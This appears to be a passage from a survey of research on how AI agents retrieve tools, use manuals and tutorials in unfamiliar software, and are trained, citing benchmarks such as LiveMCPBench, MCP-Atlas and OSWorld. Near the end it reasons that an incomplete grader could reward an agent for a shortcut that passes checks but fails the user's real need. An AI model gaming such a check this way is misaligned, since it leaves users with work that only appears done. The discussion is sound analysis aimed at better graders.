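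A search can fail because the agent asked for the wrong thing or because the program did not recognise a sensible query. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, tried to tell these apart with 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools on 70 servers. Their search program compares the query with the description of each server as well as each tool:

score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

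Both s values are cosine similarities. If both are positive, the formula squares the larger and multiplies it by the smaller, so a strong match with the server can partly make up for a weak match with the tool. The agent receives the five tools with the highest scores.

People then sorted the failures of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, into four groups. In a *query error*, the agent searched for something unsuitable. For example, when asked to summarise today's news and save it as a PDF, an agent might search for one tool that does everything, although the collection has separate tools for news and for PDFs. In a *retrieval error*, the query was reasonable but the program missed the tool. Asked to convert a YouTube video to MP3, the program could miss a downloader described as extracting audio tracks. The other two groups were incorrect tool calls and miscellaneous faults such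 as network timeouts.

Retrieval errors made up nearly half of the failures, but by the automatic judge's count the two models failed only 48 of their 190 runs. Deciding whether a failure belongs in the first or second group also takes judgement. "Convert to MP3" is a sensible query, but an agent that had searched again for "extract audio" would probably have found the tool. Mo and colleagues note that agents often fail to improve their queries after seeing poor results.

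In the same experiment, Sonnet 4 completed 61 of the 95 tasks when given only the top result, and 75 when given either the top five or the top ten. If the right tool had often ranked sixth to tenth, the longer list should have helped. The missing tools were probably much further down, where only a different query or a different kind of search would reach them. Switching to another embedding model changed the total by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

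Searching more often isn't enough. Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each searched about three times per task, but GPT-5 completed only 50 tasks. A language model judged all these results and agreed with people about 80 percent of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

### Choosing from tools the agent can already see

Other benchmarks give the agent its tools at the start, mixed with irrelevant ones. They test whether the agent can recognise the right tool rather than whether it can search for it.

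For *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 104 tasks in which one tool's output feeds into another, such as finding a national park and then checking its weather. The model then rewrote each task as a conversational request without tool names or steps, keeping any numbers needed to solve it. The agent sees the required servers along with ten irrelevant ones, which add more than 100 tools.

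A request that leaves out the names of tools can still name the concepts behind them. In one request, a user planning a camping trip asks for active alerts, visitor centre hours and places to camp, and the tools include "getAlerts", "getVisitorCenters" and "getCampgrounds". The agent has to plan a long series of calls, but the request nearly names the tools. The leaderboard covers only the rewritten requests, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting lowered scores.

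GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.749 out of 1, followed by o3 with 0.715. These scores combine automatic checks, such as whether the tools an agent calls exist, with a language model's ratings of the agent's work, so they are not success rates. GPT-5 never called a tool that did not exist, and it scored 0.767 for choosing appropriate tools and 0.677 for fulfilling the task. The models differed more in planning than in calling tools correctly, which most of them did well.

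Newer models did better on a larger and stricter test. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,000 requests that name no server, tool or argument. For each request, the agent sees 6 to 37 tools (about 15 on average) and needs about four of them. Most of the others are plausible alternatives. The grader checks the final answer against a list of facts, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75 percent of the credit, however it found the facts.

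| Model | Tasks passed | Failures mainly due to choosing the wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 3.4% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

Using the wrong tool was the main cause of only about four of Opus 4.7's 209 failures. Across all 20 models, it accounted for 9.0 percent of failures, compared with 18.7 percent for stopping too early, 15.1 percent for misunderstanding the task, and 12.0 percent for combining the results wrongly. o3 Pro called no tool in 40.1 percent of its failures.

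A program assigned each failure one main cause, so some trouble with concepts may be hidden under other labels. For example, an agent that stops early may not have realised that it needed another tool. The contrast with *LiveMCPBench* is still large, and the design of the tests explains much of it. Bandi and colleagues gave the agent the tools it needed, and choosing the wrong one was seldom its main mistake. In the test by Mo and colleagues, the agent had to find the tools first, and it failed most often at that step. The tests also used different models, so a current model might do better at searching.

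*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark usually called Toolathlon, also doesn't require the agent to search for tools. It provides only the servers that are useful for the task, although these still include an average of 70 tools. The tasks are difficult because the requests are short and vague, but the agent can work out what they mean by examining the software. In one task, the user asks the agent to update a table of job candidates from their résumés and to treat applicants for closed positions differently. The user doesn't say how to fill in the table or where to find out which positions are open. The table's existing rows show the format, and another page lists the positions.

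The best of the 2025 models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6 percent of the 108 tasks on average. It completed 51.9 percent at least once in three attempts, but only 20.4 percent all three times. GPT-5 averaged 30.6 percent, and a higher reasoning setting did not improve its result. Li and colleagues suspect that agents often stop before they have looked at enough of the software, as they did on the simulated phone. These low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well agents retrieve tools, but they show that agents can still fail many tasks once they have the tools.

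### When the first rewrite is wrong

A wrong rewrite is more damaging than a weak search result because the agent may base all its later searches on it. In the invented example, suppose the agent rewrites the budget request as "Keep track of colleagues' changes". The best matches are the two pages on tracked changes, so the agent turns on recording and then looks for a way to make it secure. It finds Protecting Changes, which adds a password and seems to be what the user asked for. According to *Security*, a documentation page on these settings, other users then need the password to disable the recording but can still make changes. Anyone can therefore still overwrite the totals, even though each search found what the agent was looking for.

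Repeating a search helps much less when the attempts share a mistake. If each rewritten query had an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, three queries would all be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the second and third only refine the first, they keep any mistake in it, and the chance that all three are wrong stays at 20 percent.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found something similar in *TheMCPCompany*, where they wrote ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a particular resource, and seven complex ones, such as repairing a broken application. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the simple tasks but only one of the complex ones. The models searched the same collection of tools for both kinds of task, so they could find a tool when they knew what it should do.

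On the complex tasks, agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking. When an application could not connect to its database, for example, they assumed the problem was how it stored its passwords and keys. An agent with the wrong diagnosis can find the tools that match it and use them correctly without repairing anything. The agents often did not check whether the application worked afterwards. The complex tasks also required more steps and changes to program code, so wrong diagnoses explain only part of the difference, and seventeen tasks are too few for precise comparisons.

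Esfandiarpoor and colleagues credit much of GPT-5's success on the office tasks to its trying different queries, or an entirely different solution, after a failure. An agent could also search with two competing rewrites of the request from the start and read the best pages from each. With the second and third queries in the invented example, it would find both sheet protection and tracked changes, and could learn from the pages that only sheet protection stops people from editing cells.

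Every rewrite may still be wrong, and the agent can catch this only by testing the result against the user's original words. For the budget, this means trying to overwrite a total.

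## Do manuals, tutorials and stored skills help agents in unfamiliar software?

An agent that has found LibreOffice's page on protecting cells still has to follow it correctly. If it does, it could finish the budget task without having learned anything about Calc in training.

An agent can learn about unfamiliar software from manuals, which describe features one by one, or from tutorials, which work through an example. It can also use *skills*, which are procedures stored so that an agent can reuse them with new values. The agent reads this material while it works, and the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. This is attractive for software too rare or too new to justify training a model for it.

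### Writing a plan from a manual

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, describe MAGE, a system that turns a manual into a plan before the agent's first click:

1. An embedding model finds the five sections of the manual (out of 536 for Calc) that are closest in meaning to the user's request.
2. A planning model with 27 billion parameters reads the request, the first screenshot and these sections, and writes a short numbered list of actions.
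3. A smaller agent, such as UI-TARS-1.5-7B, receives the plan along with the request. The plan stays fixed, but the agent chooses each action from what is on the screen.

On OSWorld's 47 Calc tasks, UI-TARS completed an average of 6.8 tasks without a plan and 12 in a single run with these plans. Its results without a plan had a standard deviation of about three tasks, so the gain is promising but uncertain. MAGE's larger published gains also reflect training on tasks made from the manual.

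The manual may not account for all of the improvement, because a plan from a larger model can help even without a manual. Plans by o3 helped the same agent in this way in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. In one of MAGE's tasks, the agent without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. It finished in seven steps with a plan written without the manual, and in five when the plan included the manual's keyboard shortcut for the Format Cells dialog.

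Yoon and colleagues also varied what the planner received, this time with an agent that had trained on the manual-based tasks.

| What the planner received | Calc tasks completed, of 47 |
|---|---|
| Best five sections of the 2021 manual | 16 |
| Best ten sections | 12 |
| Sections ranked sixth to tenth | 7 |
| Five random sections | 13 |
| Best five sections of the 2010 manual | 12 |
| Best five, with half of the 2021 manual missing | 10 |
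| Best five, with three quarters missing | 8 |
| Nothing (the agent had no plan) | 7 |

Random sections did almost twice as well as sections ranked sixth to tenth. The planner can probably identify a random section as irrelevant and plan without it. A section ranked seventh may describe a similar feature and lead the planner to use the wrong feature, as Calc's page on protecting tracked changes could in the budget task. Only the figure of 16 is an average over several runs, so this explanation needs a larger test.

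Every version of the manual that Yoon and colleagues tested beat having no plan, and they conclude from this that an old or incomplete manual is still useful. But random sections also beat having no plan, and the 2010 manual did no better than random sections, so its content may not have helped the planner.

Human reviewers judged that the plans for 34 of the 47 tasks described a valid procedure. The agent completed only 16 tasks, so it must have failed at least about 18 despite having a workable procedure.

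### Concept cards and tested skills

Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TutorialGUI*, came closest to measuring knowledge of concepts separately from lists of steps. Their system prepares a library for each program in advance:

1. A model reads the official tutorials and writes candidate skills and *knowledge cards*. A skill has a goal, preconditions, values to fill in, steps and an expected result. A card explains something without giving a full procedure. One card for the astronomy program Celestia explains why its data on the International Space Station's orbit goes out of date.
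2. An agent replays each skill in the real program and adds steps that the tutorial left out. A model checks the screenshots for the expected result, and the system discards a skill after three failed attempts.
3. The system explores from the skills that worked, looking for operations that could follow, precede or resemble them. After making a molecule's surface solid in the viewer ChimeraX, for example, it might adjust the transparency or try a dotted surface. New skills must also pass a replay.
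4. When a user makes a request, the working agent's model looks through summaries of the library and picks at most two skills and one card.

The tutorials yielded 467 working skills, and exploration brought the total to 997. There were also 1,715 cards.

Fu and colleagues tested the library on 169 tasks in six scientific programs. GPT-5.5's average success rate rose from 19.9 to 48.2 percent, Kimi K2.5's from 9.2 to 24.3 percent and Qwen3.8-Max's from 30.4 to 45.3 percent. Qwen3.8-Max had also built the library, so its gain of 15 points cannot have come from a stronger model's advice.

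The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates when it received only part of the library. GRASS GIS is a mapping program, and KAlgebra is a graphing calculator.

| What GPT-5.5 received | GRASS GIS | KAlgebra | ChimeraX | Average of all six programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7% | 12.9% | 44.8% | 19.9% |
| Cards only | 31.4% | 48.4% | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Cards and untested tutorial skills | 6.9% | 57.0% | 49.4% | 25.9% |
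| Cards and tested tutorial skills | 8.8% | 59.1% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| All tested skills, no cards | 42.2% | 64.5% | 86.2% | 41.1% |
| All tested skills and cards | 49.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% | 48.2% |

Cards alone added 12.5 points to the average, and the full set of skills alone added 21.1. Together they added 28.3, less than the sum of the separate gains, so they partly supply the same knowledge. For example, a skill called "Fetch a structure through the Fetch by ID dialog" names the feature as well as the steps, and some cards contain commands. The experiment tested explanations and procedures separately, but because of this overlap it does not show how much of the gain came from closing concept gaps.

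Surprisingly, the paper found that cards alone worked better than cards combined with skills from the tutorials, even after the system had tested those skills. In GRASS GIS, adding the tested skills lowered success from 31.4 to 8.8 percent, worse than with no help, yet the larger library from exploration raised it to 49.0 percent. A likely explanation is that the tutorials did not cover the operations these tasks needed, and GPT-5.5 followed the nearest stored procedure when working from the card would have been better. Testing would not catch this problem, because a replay can show that a skill works as described but not that it suits the next request.

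Other ways of using the same kind of material helped GPT-5.5 less. Plain retrieval from the tutorials brought its average to 24.6 percent, and three other systems that build skills from guides brought it to between 24.7 and 28.6 percent. With each of those three systems, the share of tasks it completed in the document editor TeXstudio fell from 25 percent without help to between 4 and 10 percent. There are only 16 TeXstudio tasks, so this is a loss of two or three tasks per run.

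### Searching only when the agent is unsure

A system can also leave the agent to decide when it needs a document. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, built VLAA-GUI this way:

1. The main model writes down one to three things that must be visible on the screen when the task is complete.
2. At each step it can operate the interface, call for code, or send a "How to" question to a second model with access to web search. Its instructions say to search when it is unsure how to do something in the interface.
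3. The second model returns a short written tutorial, which the main model can consult for the rest of the task.
4. When the main model wants to stop, a separate judge looks for evidence that the task is complete and can send it back to work. Another check makes it change its approach if it keeps repeating itself.

In one task, the user says that the slide number in a LibreOffice Impress presentation is barely visible and asks for it to be red. The agent changed the colour on a master slide, the template that controls how ordinary slides look, and tried to stop. The judge objected that the number was still grey. The agent then searched and read in a tutorial that a presentation can have several master slides, each of which needs the change. It found a second one, changed it and, after another objection, saved the file. The agent already had the right approach before it searched, but it needed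 the tutorial to learn that there might be more than one master slide, which neither the request nor the first screen revealed.

VLAA-GUI completed 77.5 percent of 361 OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Han and colleagues also ran it with two other models, removing one part at a time. They tested it on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, as well.

| Test, model and step limit | Full system | No search | No completion check | No loop check |
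|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 68.8% | 65.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 63.1% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 58.9% |
| Windows, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 61.0% | 53.9% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Windows, Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 60.4% | 49.4% | 51.3% | 52.6% |

In these tests, search raised scores on OSWorld by 0.6 to 3.0 points, or about 2 to 11 tasks, and some of that could be chance. On Windows, it raised scores by 7 to 11 points. However, the second model was Gemini 3 Pro, which is larger than Gemini 3 Flash, so part of Flash's gain may come from consulting a stronger model rather than from the web pages.

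When Flash was limited to 15 steps, access to search lowered its OSWorld score by 9.7 points. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the steps that searching uses. That may be only part of the reason, because in a separate test on 60 tasks with a limit of 100 steps, adding search reduced the average number of actions from 16.8 to 12.7. A good tutorial can save more steps than it takes to find and read, but a bad one can leave an agent that is near its limit with too few steps to finish the task.

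### Predicting what an action will do

An agent working on the budget might consider ticking the Protected box for the totals. With only general knowledge, it may expect this to lock them. If it has read LibreOffice's page, it can predict that the box will have no effect until it also protects the sheet, and choose a different action.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses tutorials to help predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. When the agent is uncertain, it proposes several possible actions. A *world model*, which predicts the software's responses, uses the tutorial to simulate the next few steps after each action. The same language model serves as both agent and world model. It ranks the predicted outcomes against each other, and the agent takes the action with the best outcome.

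The table shows success rates on 87 OSWorld tasks, chosen because tutorials for them existed.

| Model | No tutorial | Tutorial in the prompt | Prediction, no tutorial | Prediction with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |

Adding the tutorial to the prompt did not help either of the two Claude models, but using it to compare possible actions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate by 10 points. Retrieval worked well, with a recall of more than 85 percent in the top five results, so the difference came mostly from how the agent used the tutorial. On websites, adding a tutorial to the prompt already helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost 4 points, and using it to compare actions added only another 2.

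The last two columns differ in more than the tutorial, because the system without one also scores outcomes separately instead of ranking them. Predicting outcomes may also be unnecessary. Fu and colleagues cite a November 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, *Computer-use agents gain little benefit from a world model when conditioned on tutorials*, whose system gives the tutorial both to the model that proposes actions and to a judge that chooses among them. If this works as well as predicting outcomes, the benefit comes from checking each action against the tutorial before taking it.

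### Having the right page and not following it

*DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 817 tasks that annotators wrote from the official documentation of 20 desktop applications. Agents had 15 steps to find the right page in a web browser and then 50 steps to carry out the task. For comparison, agents also tried the tasks without searching and when they were given the correct page. All six agents in the main test were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

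| Agent | Found the right page | Completed without a document | Completed after searching | Completed with the right page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.9% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

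Qwen3-VL-8B was by far the best at finding pages but among the worst at completing tasks. Better retrieval would help these models very little, because even when given the right page, no agent gained as much as 2 points over having no document.

Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of the failures. Some agents started the task without searching, even though they were told to search first. Others reached the official site but stopped on a loosely related page, or relied on a third-party tutorial. Agents that had the how-to instructions often opened the right menu without making the change, or skipped a prerequisite such as switching to edit mode. One agent had to add an editor to a book chapter in the reference manager Zotero. The instructions were to create a second line for the editor, but the agent changed the existing author into an editor.

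The scores are low partly because the grading is strict and some of the pages listed as correct are wrong. One agent had to set up a folder for test code in the programming environment PyCharm. It created the folder and marked it correctly, but failed because nothing in the record confirmed that the folder's icon had changed. For a task in the Java editor IntelliJ IDEA, the page listed as correct comes from the manual of a game engine. The paper's example of an agent stopping on a loosely related page is a task about snapping images into place in the 3D program Blender. The agent had opened the page on snapping, but the page listed as correct is about a sunbeam effect. These problems do not explain why supplying the right page made so little difference.

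Stronger models might follow documents better. A version of Qwen3-VL four times as large completed 6.2 percent of the tasks, only a small improvement. But DocOS reports no results for models such as GPT-5.5, which improved so much with TutorialGUI's library.

### When do documents help?

Documents help most in rare software. The largest gain with unchanged weights came in scientific programs, where GPT-5.5 started at 20 percent, while search added little to agents that already completed about 70 percent of OSWorld. MAGE shows a similar pattern in Slack, a workplace chat program absent from several widely used benchmarks. Nobody outside the developers knows how much of Slack the agents saw in training, however. UI-TARS rose from 26.7 to 49.3 percent in Slack and from 36.8 to 47.3 percent on OSWorld, but these gains include the effect of training.

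A document helps less when operating the program is only part of the difficulty. With TutorialGUI's library, GPT-5.5 completed two of 26 tasks in the proof assistant Lean 4, up from one without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the tasks, the model's ability in the field and the quality of the tutorials may all have limited the gain.

There is much less evidence on whether documents help when a program has changed since the model's training. They ought to help if a command has moved, but none of these experiments compares agents on the same program before and after an update. The test with Calc's 2010 manual covers the opposite case, a document older than the software. Even a current manual can mislead an agent that trusts it over the screen. One agent followed Microsoft's documented route to a Word command that was also on the open tab.

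The case for documentation is stronger when a task has hidden conditions. An agent can easily miss the second master slide or Calc's inactive Protected box on the screen, but a manual can describe either in a sentence. Such conditions are worth looking up even when the agent already knows the right feature, because an agent confident in the procedure will not search for a condition it has never heard of. VLAA-GUI's agent looked up master slides only after the judge had rejected its work.

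### Do these tasks contain a concept gap?

Most of the evidence comes from requests that name a feature but leave out the steps for using it. Liu and colleagues print 14 sample tasks from DocOS, and every one names the feature. One task is to fix display problems in the flashcard program Anki "by enabling software rendering", and another is to merge duplicates in Zotero "using the Duplicate Items view". The annotators started from help pages, so the requests use the pages' vocabulary. An agent can copy these words into a search engine, but a user who knows only that the screen flickers could not supply them.

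Some OSWorld requests don't name the software concept the agent needs. The user with the faint slide number, for example, never mentions master slides. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor position in a document. Without a tutorial, the agent took "copy" literally, lost the cursor position and got stuck. With the tutorial, it found the Insert Image command. These are single examples, and the benchmark's overall scores combine such requests with ones that name the feature, such as a request for a pivot table.

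A concept gap would also affect the three main designs differently. MAGE searches the manual with the user's own words, so the budget request could bring up the page on subtotals. VLAA-GUI's agent writes its own question, so it has to guess the concept or describe the operation well enough for the search to find it. TutorialGUI's agent looks through summaries of what the program can do. Recognising "protect a sheet" in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, but the list has to be short enough to read.

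A direct test would give agents the Anki task in two wordings, the original and "Anki's window keeps flickering on my Linux laptop", each with and without the manual. If the manual helped only with the original wording, it would be supplying steps. If it helped at least as much with the complaint about flickering, agents would also be using it to identify the relevant concept.

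## Can training teach agents to connect goals with operations?

An agent that relies on manuals has to find and follow the right page for each new task. Training changes the model's weights instead. A model trained on enough requests like "can't mess up the totals" paired with sheet protection could connect the two without looking anything up. Whether it learns to do this depends on what the training examples contain.

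### What recorded clicks leave out

The simplest training example is a recording of someone using a program, made up of a screenshot, the click that followed and the next screenshot. It shows what the click did but seldom why the person made it. In Calc, a click on the Tools menu could be the first step towards protecting a sheet, checking the spelling or running a macro.

Attaching a goal to each recording may not be enough to teach a model to connect goals with clicks. If every screen in the training data comes with only one goal, the model can predict the click from the screen alone. It needs the goal only when the same screen appears with different goals that call for different clicks.

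The training in *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) separates choosing a step from carrying it out. In these formulas, s is the screen, h the user's goal, c the history, ℓ the low-level instruction for the next step, and a the action:

Planning loss = −Σ log [P(ℓ | s, h, c) × P(a | s, h, c, ℓ)]

Action loss = −Σ log P(a | s, c, ℓ)

Training lowers each loss by making the recorded steps more probable. The action loss does not include the goal, so lowering it only teaches the model to carry out a step it is given. The model learns to choose steps because training also raises the first factor of the planning loss, the probability of the right step given the goal.

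### Writing the goal after the action

People can write goals for training, but this is slow and expensive. A language model can invent them cheaply, but if it has seen only an app's first screen, it will miss much of what the app can do. Sun and colleagues therefore reversed the order, in a method they call *reverse task synthesis*:

1. A simple program works its way through an app or website by clicking, typing and scrolling. It saves the screens before and after each action.
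2. GPT-4o describes each action as a low-level instruction, then writes a goal the action could serve. For a click that opened a dropdown menu, the goal might be to configure the app's settings.
3. GPT-4o attempts the goal in the real software, and the attempt becomes a training example.
4. GPT-4o scores each attempt from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence. Training uses high-scoring attempts more often but does not discard incomplete ones.

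Qwen2-VL-7B completed 17.4 percent of AndroidWorld tasks after this training and 9.8 percent after training on tasks that GPT-4o had invented in advance. The next table shows the share of AndroidControl steps that three models got right after each kind of training. The ratio of the two scores is again a rough estimate of how often the model picks the right next step.

| Model | Invented tasks: goal only / step stated | Ratio | OS-Genesis: goal only / step stated | Ratio |
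|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 25.0% / 66.7% | 0.37 | 33.4% / 73.4% | 0.46 |
| InternVL2-8B | 23.4% / 64.7% | 0.36 | 35.8% / 71.4% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.4% / 71.5% | 0.55 | 44.5% / 74.2% | 0.60 |

The ratio is higher with OS-Genesis for all three models, so its examples appear better at teaching models to choose steps. But Qwen2-VL-7B already had a ratio of 0.62 (28.9 to 46.4 percent) before either kind of training, so most of what it gained from OS-Genesis was skill in carrying out steps.

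Goals written after exploration have the advantage that the software can fulfil them. GPT-4o's attempts at 500 tasks written by people made worse training data than an equal number of attempts from OS-Genesis. Recordings of people doing the tasks were better still, and models trained on OS-Genesis data succeeded a little over 80 percent as often as models trained on those recordings.

### Does the written goal still leave anything to infer?

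*HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the recordings produced by random exploration contain only trivial actions, such as opening a menu. The paper's system looks for actions that are harder to interpret, such as clicking one of several identical plus icons with different functions, or operations that need a prerequisite step. Ticking Calc's Protected box would be a good example.

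HATS also checks each written goal by having a model carry it out. If the model reproduces less than 70 percent of the original actions, the system adds missing context to the goal and tries again. Qwen2-VL-7B completed 24.4 percent of AndroidWorld tasks after this training. Shao and colleagues report 11.5 percent for the same model trained with OS-Genesis, but Sun and colleagues had earlier reported 17.4 percent for that combination, so the improvement may be closer to 7 points than 13.

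This check makes the examples more reliable, but it could also remove the concept gap. Suppose the written goal is "Make sure my colleagues can't mess up the totals" and the model chooses the wrong feature. The system might rewrite the goal to mention sheet protection. A model trained on this example would practise the steps for protecting a sheet, but not inferring from the goal that the sheet needs protection.

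Two newer systems generate requests that describe outcomes. In *OS-Helix* (2026), an agent explores a program with a real file open, then writes a request and a list of observable success conditions without prescribing a solution. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) compares the data before and after a series of tool calls and writes a request for that change. These requests are more likely to contain a concept gap, although a model that has just seen a button called "Protect Sheet" may still use that name in the request.

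### Training on manuals and forums

A model can also learn from the documents that other agents look up while they work. For *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected official documentation for programs such as LibreOffice and Microsoft Office, along with forum posts and pages from question-and-answer sites. They used language models to rewrite this material as questions and answers, some about whole tasks and others about a single step on a screenshot. They also trained their GUI-Owl-1.5 models to describe the screen that would follow an action.

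GUI-Owl-1.5 started from Qwen3-VL. The table compares the two on GUI Knowledge Bench.

| What the model must identify | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The function of a control | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| The screen that follows an action | 59.0% | 66.9% |
| The exact place, direction or text of an action | 51.6% | 61.6% |
| Whether the task is complete | 67.4% | 73.5% |
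| The right order of steps | 78.0% | 80.6% |

The model improved most on questions about actions and their effects. Its score fell slightly on questions about what a control is for, although that knowledge is closer to what an agent needs for a concept gap. In the versions that reason before answering, the score for ordering steps fell from 91.3 to 77.7 percent.

None of this shows what the manuals and forums contributed, because GUI-Owl-1.5 also trained on recorded tasks and single controls. Xu and colleagues tested removing two other components. One was a written account added to every recorded step, which described what was on the screen, whether the last action had worked and how far the task had progressed. Without these accounts, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's success rate fell from 52.9 to 47.4 percent on OSWorld and from 71.6 to 65.0 percent on AndroidWorld. The accounts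 connect each click to the goal, but they also help the model remember facts, and losing either benefit could explain the drop.

The other component was a set of recordings from simulated programs. Without them, the score on the team's own desktop test fell from 75.4 to 42.0 percent. That test includes document and spreadsheet editing, which the simulated programs were built to teach.

### Rewriting tutorials as chains

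Tutorials usually state a goal and show the steps in order, but they may not explain why each step is necessary. *HyMobileAgent* (Hy Vision Team, 2026) uses a teacher model to fill in the reasons. The teacher receives a video clip together with later clips, which show what each action led to. For manuals and forum posts, it also receives explanatory passages or the surrounding discussion. It then writes a chain of reasoning from the current screen to the user's goal, the subgoals and the next action.

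An invented record for the budget spreadsheet could look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Screen state | A budget is open in Calc. The total cells hold formulas, and the spending cells for the coming months are empty. |
| Goal | Colleagues can enter monthly spending but cannot change the totals. |
| Subgoals | Select the spending cells, clear their Protected box, protect the sheet, then check that a total refuses changes and a spending cell accepts them. |
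| Next action | Drag across the empty spending cells to select them. |

A bare recording of this step would contain two screenshots and the start and end points of the drag. The chain adds the reason for selecting those cells and the clue that colleagues need to fill them in.

Two changes would make the record better practice for inference. The goal could use the user's own words, "Make sure my colleagues can't mess up the totals in this budget," so that the model has to infer that the budget needs protection. A second record could pair the same screen with the goal "Keep a record of who changes what," where the next action is to open the menu for tracked changes. With both records in the training data, the model can't predict the action from the screen alone.

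HyMobileAgent completed 82.6 percent of AndroidWorld tasks. The Hy Vision Team does not separate the effect of the tutorial chains from that of its other training data, so this score is not evidence that the chains work.

### What T2T taught its model

The *T2T Technical Report* describes a larger attempt to use tutorials, with nearly 17,000 videos. GPT-5.5 split each video into tasks, then wrote a request and a short plan for each task and listed its actions. The team turned these into 658,000 planning examples, in which the model explains its reasoning before it acts, but did not use them for fine-tuning. Most of the 346,000 examples it did use gave the goal and asked for the next action.

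About nine tenths of T2T's net improvement on AndroidControl's low-level test came from scrolling, and the gain does not show that the model became better at inferring steps from goals.

AgentNetBench, a desktop test, is more relevant because it gives no step instructions. The score there rose only from 63.6 to 65.2 percent. The original model never correctly marked a task as finished, while the trained one did so in about a fifth of cases. By a rough count, that change alone added as much to the score as the whole net gain. The two models also used different prompts, so the improvement may not come entirely from the training.

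OSWorld-G has 564 items, each worded in two ways. The second wording replaces most descriptions of a control's function with descriptions of its appearance and position. The original model scored 56.9 percent with the first wording and 66.0 percent with the second. The trained model scored 61.5 and 70.7 percent. Training improved both scores, but functional wording still lowered the score by about 9 points.

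T2T's model also failed to recognise when the control it needed was not on the screen, getting none of 54 such items right. The team had collected examples of missing controls but did not train on them. Xu and colleagues did include such examples, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct got 42.6 percent of these items right.

### What does the grader reward?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts tasks repeatedly, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. An automatic grader determines which attempts succeeded. For HyMobileAgent, the Hy Vision Team wrote a list of conditions for each task in advance, and an attempt earned the reward only if it met all of them.

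If the grader for the budget task checks only that nobody can edit the totals, an agent passes whether it locks the whole sheet or leaves the spending cells open. HyMobileAgent and GUI-Owl-1.5 both learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, and Xu and colleagues point out that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result. Training with this grader would therefore not teach the agent to prefer the sheet that colleagues can use.

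Training could even make the agent worse. Locking the whole sheet takes fewer steps than the full procedure, so less can go wrong. If the agent succeeded at this shortcut 95 percent of the time and at the full procedure 80 percent of the time, the shortcut would earn more reward on average.

This is an inference from how the reward works, not an experimental result. Research on graders supports the assumption behind it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that failing a check is evidence of a mistake, but an answer that passes every check may still contain mistakes the checks missed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that a list of conditions cannot cover every unwanted side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and recommends reviewing the agent's actions separately.

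Better graders produce better agents. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the grader can have another program inspect the software after the agent has finished, instead of relying on screenshots. Training with this grader's rewards raised the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in four attempts by 3.21 percentage points. But inspection helps with an unstated requirement only if the grader checks for it. OS-Helix fixes the success conditions before a separate agent writes the grading code, so the code is likely to omit any requirement missing from those conditions.

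In the budget example, the request could stay vague while the grader tried to edit both a total and a spending cell. Agents would earn the reward only if they left the spending cells open, and they could find the clue to do so in the sheet. If the reward instead depended on AmbiBench's hidden drink orders, agents would learn to guess.

### Software the model has not trained on

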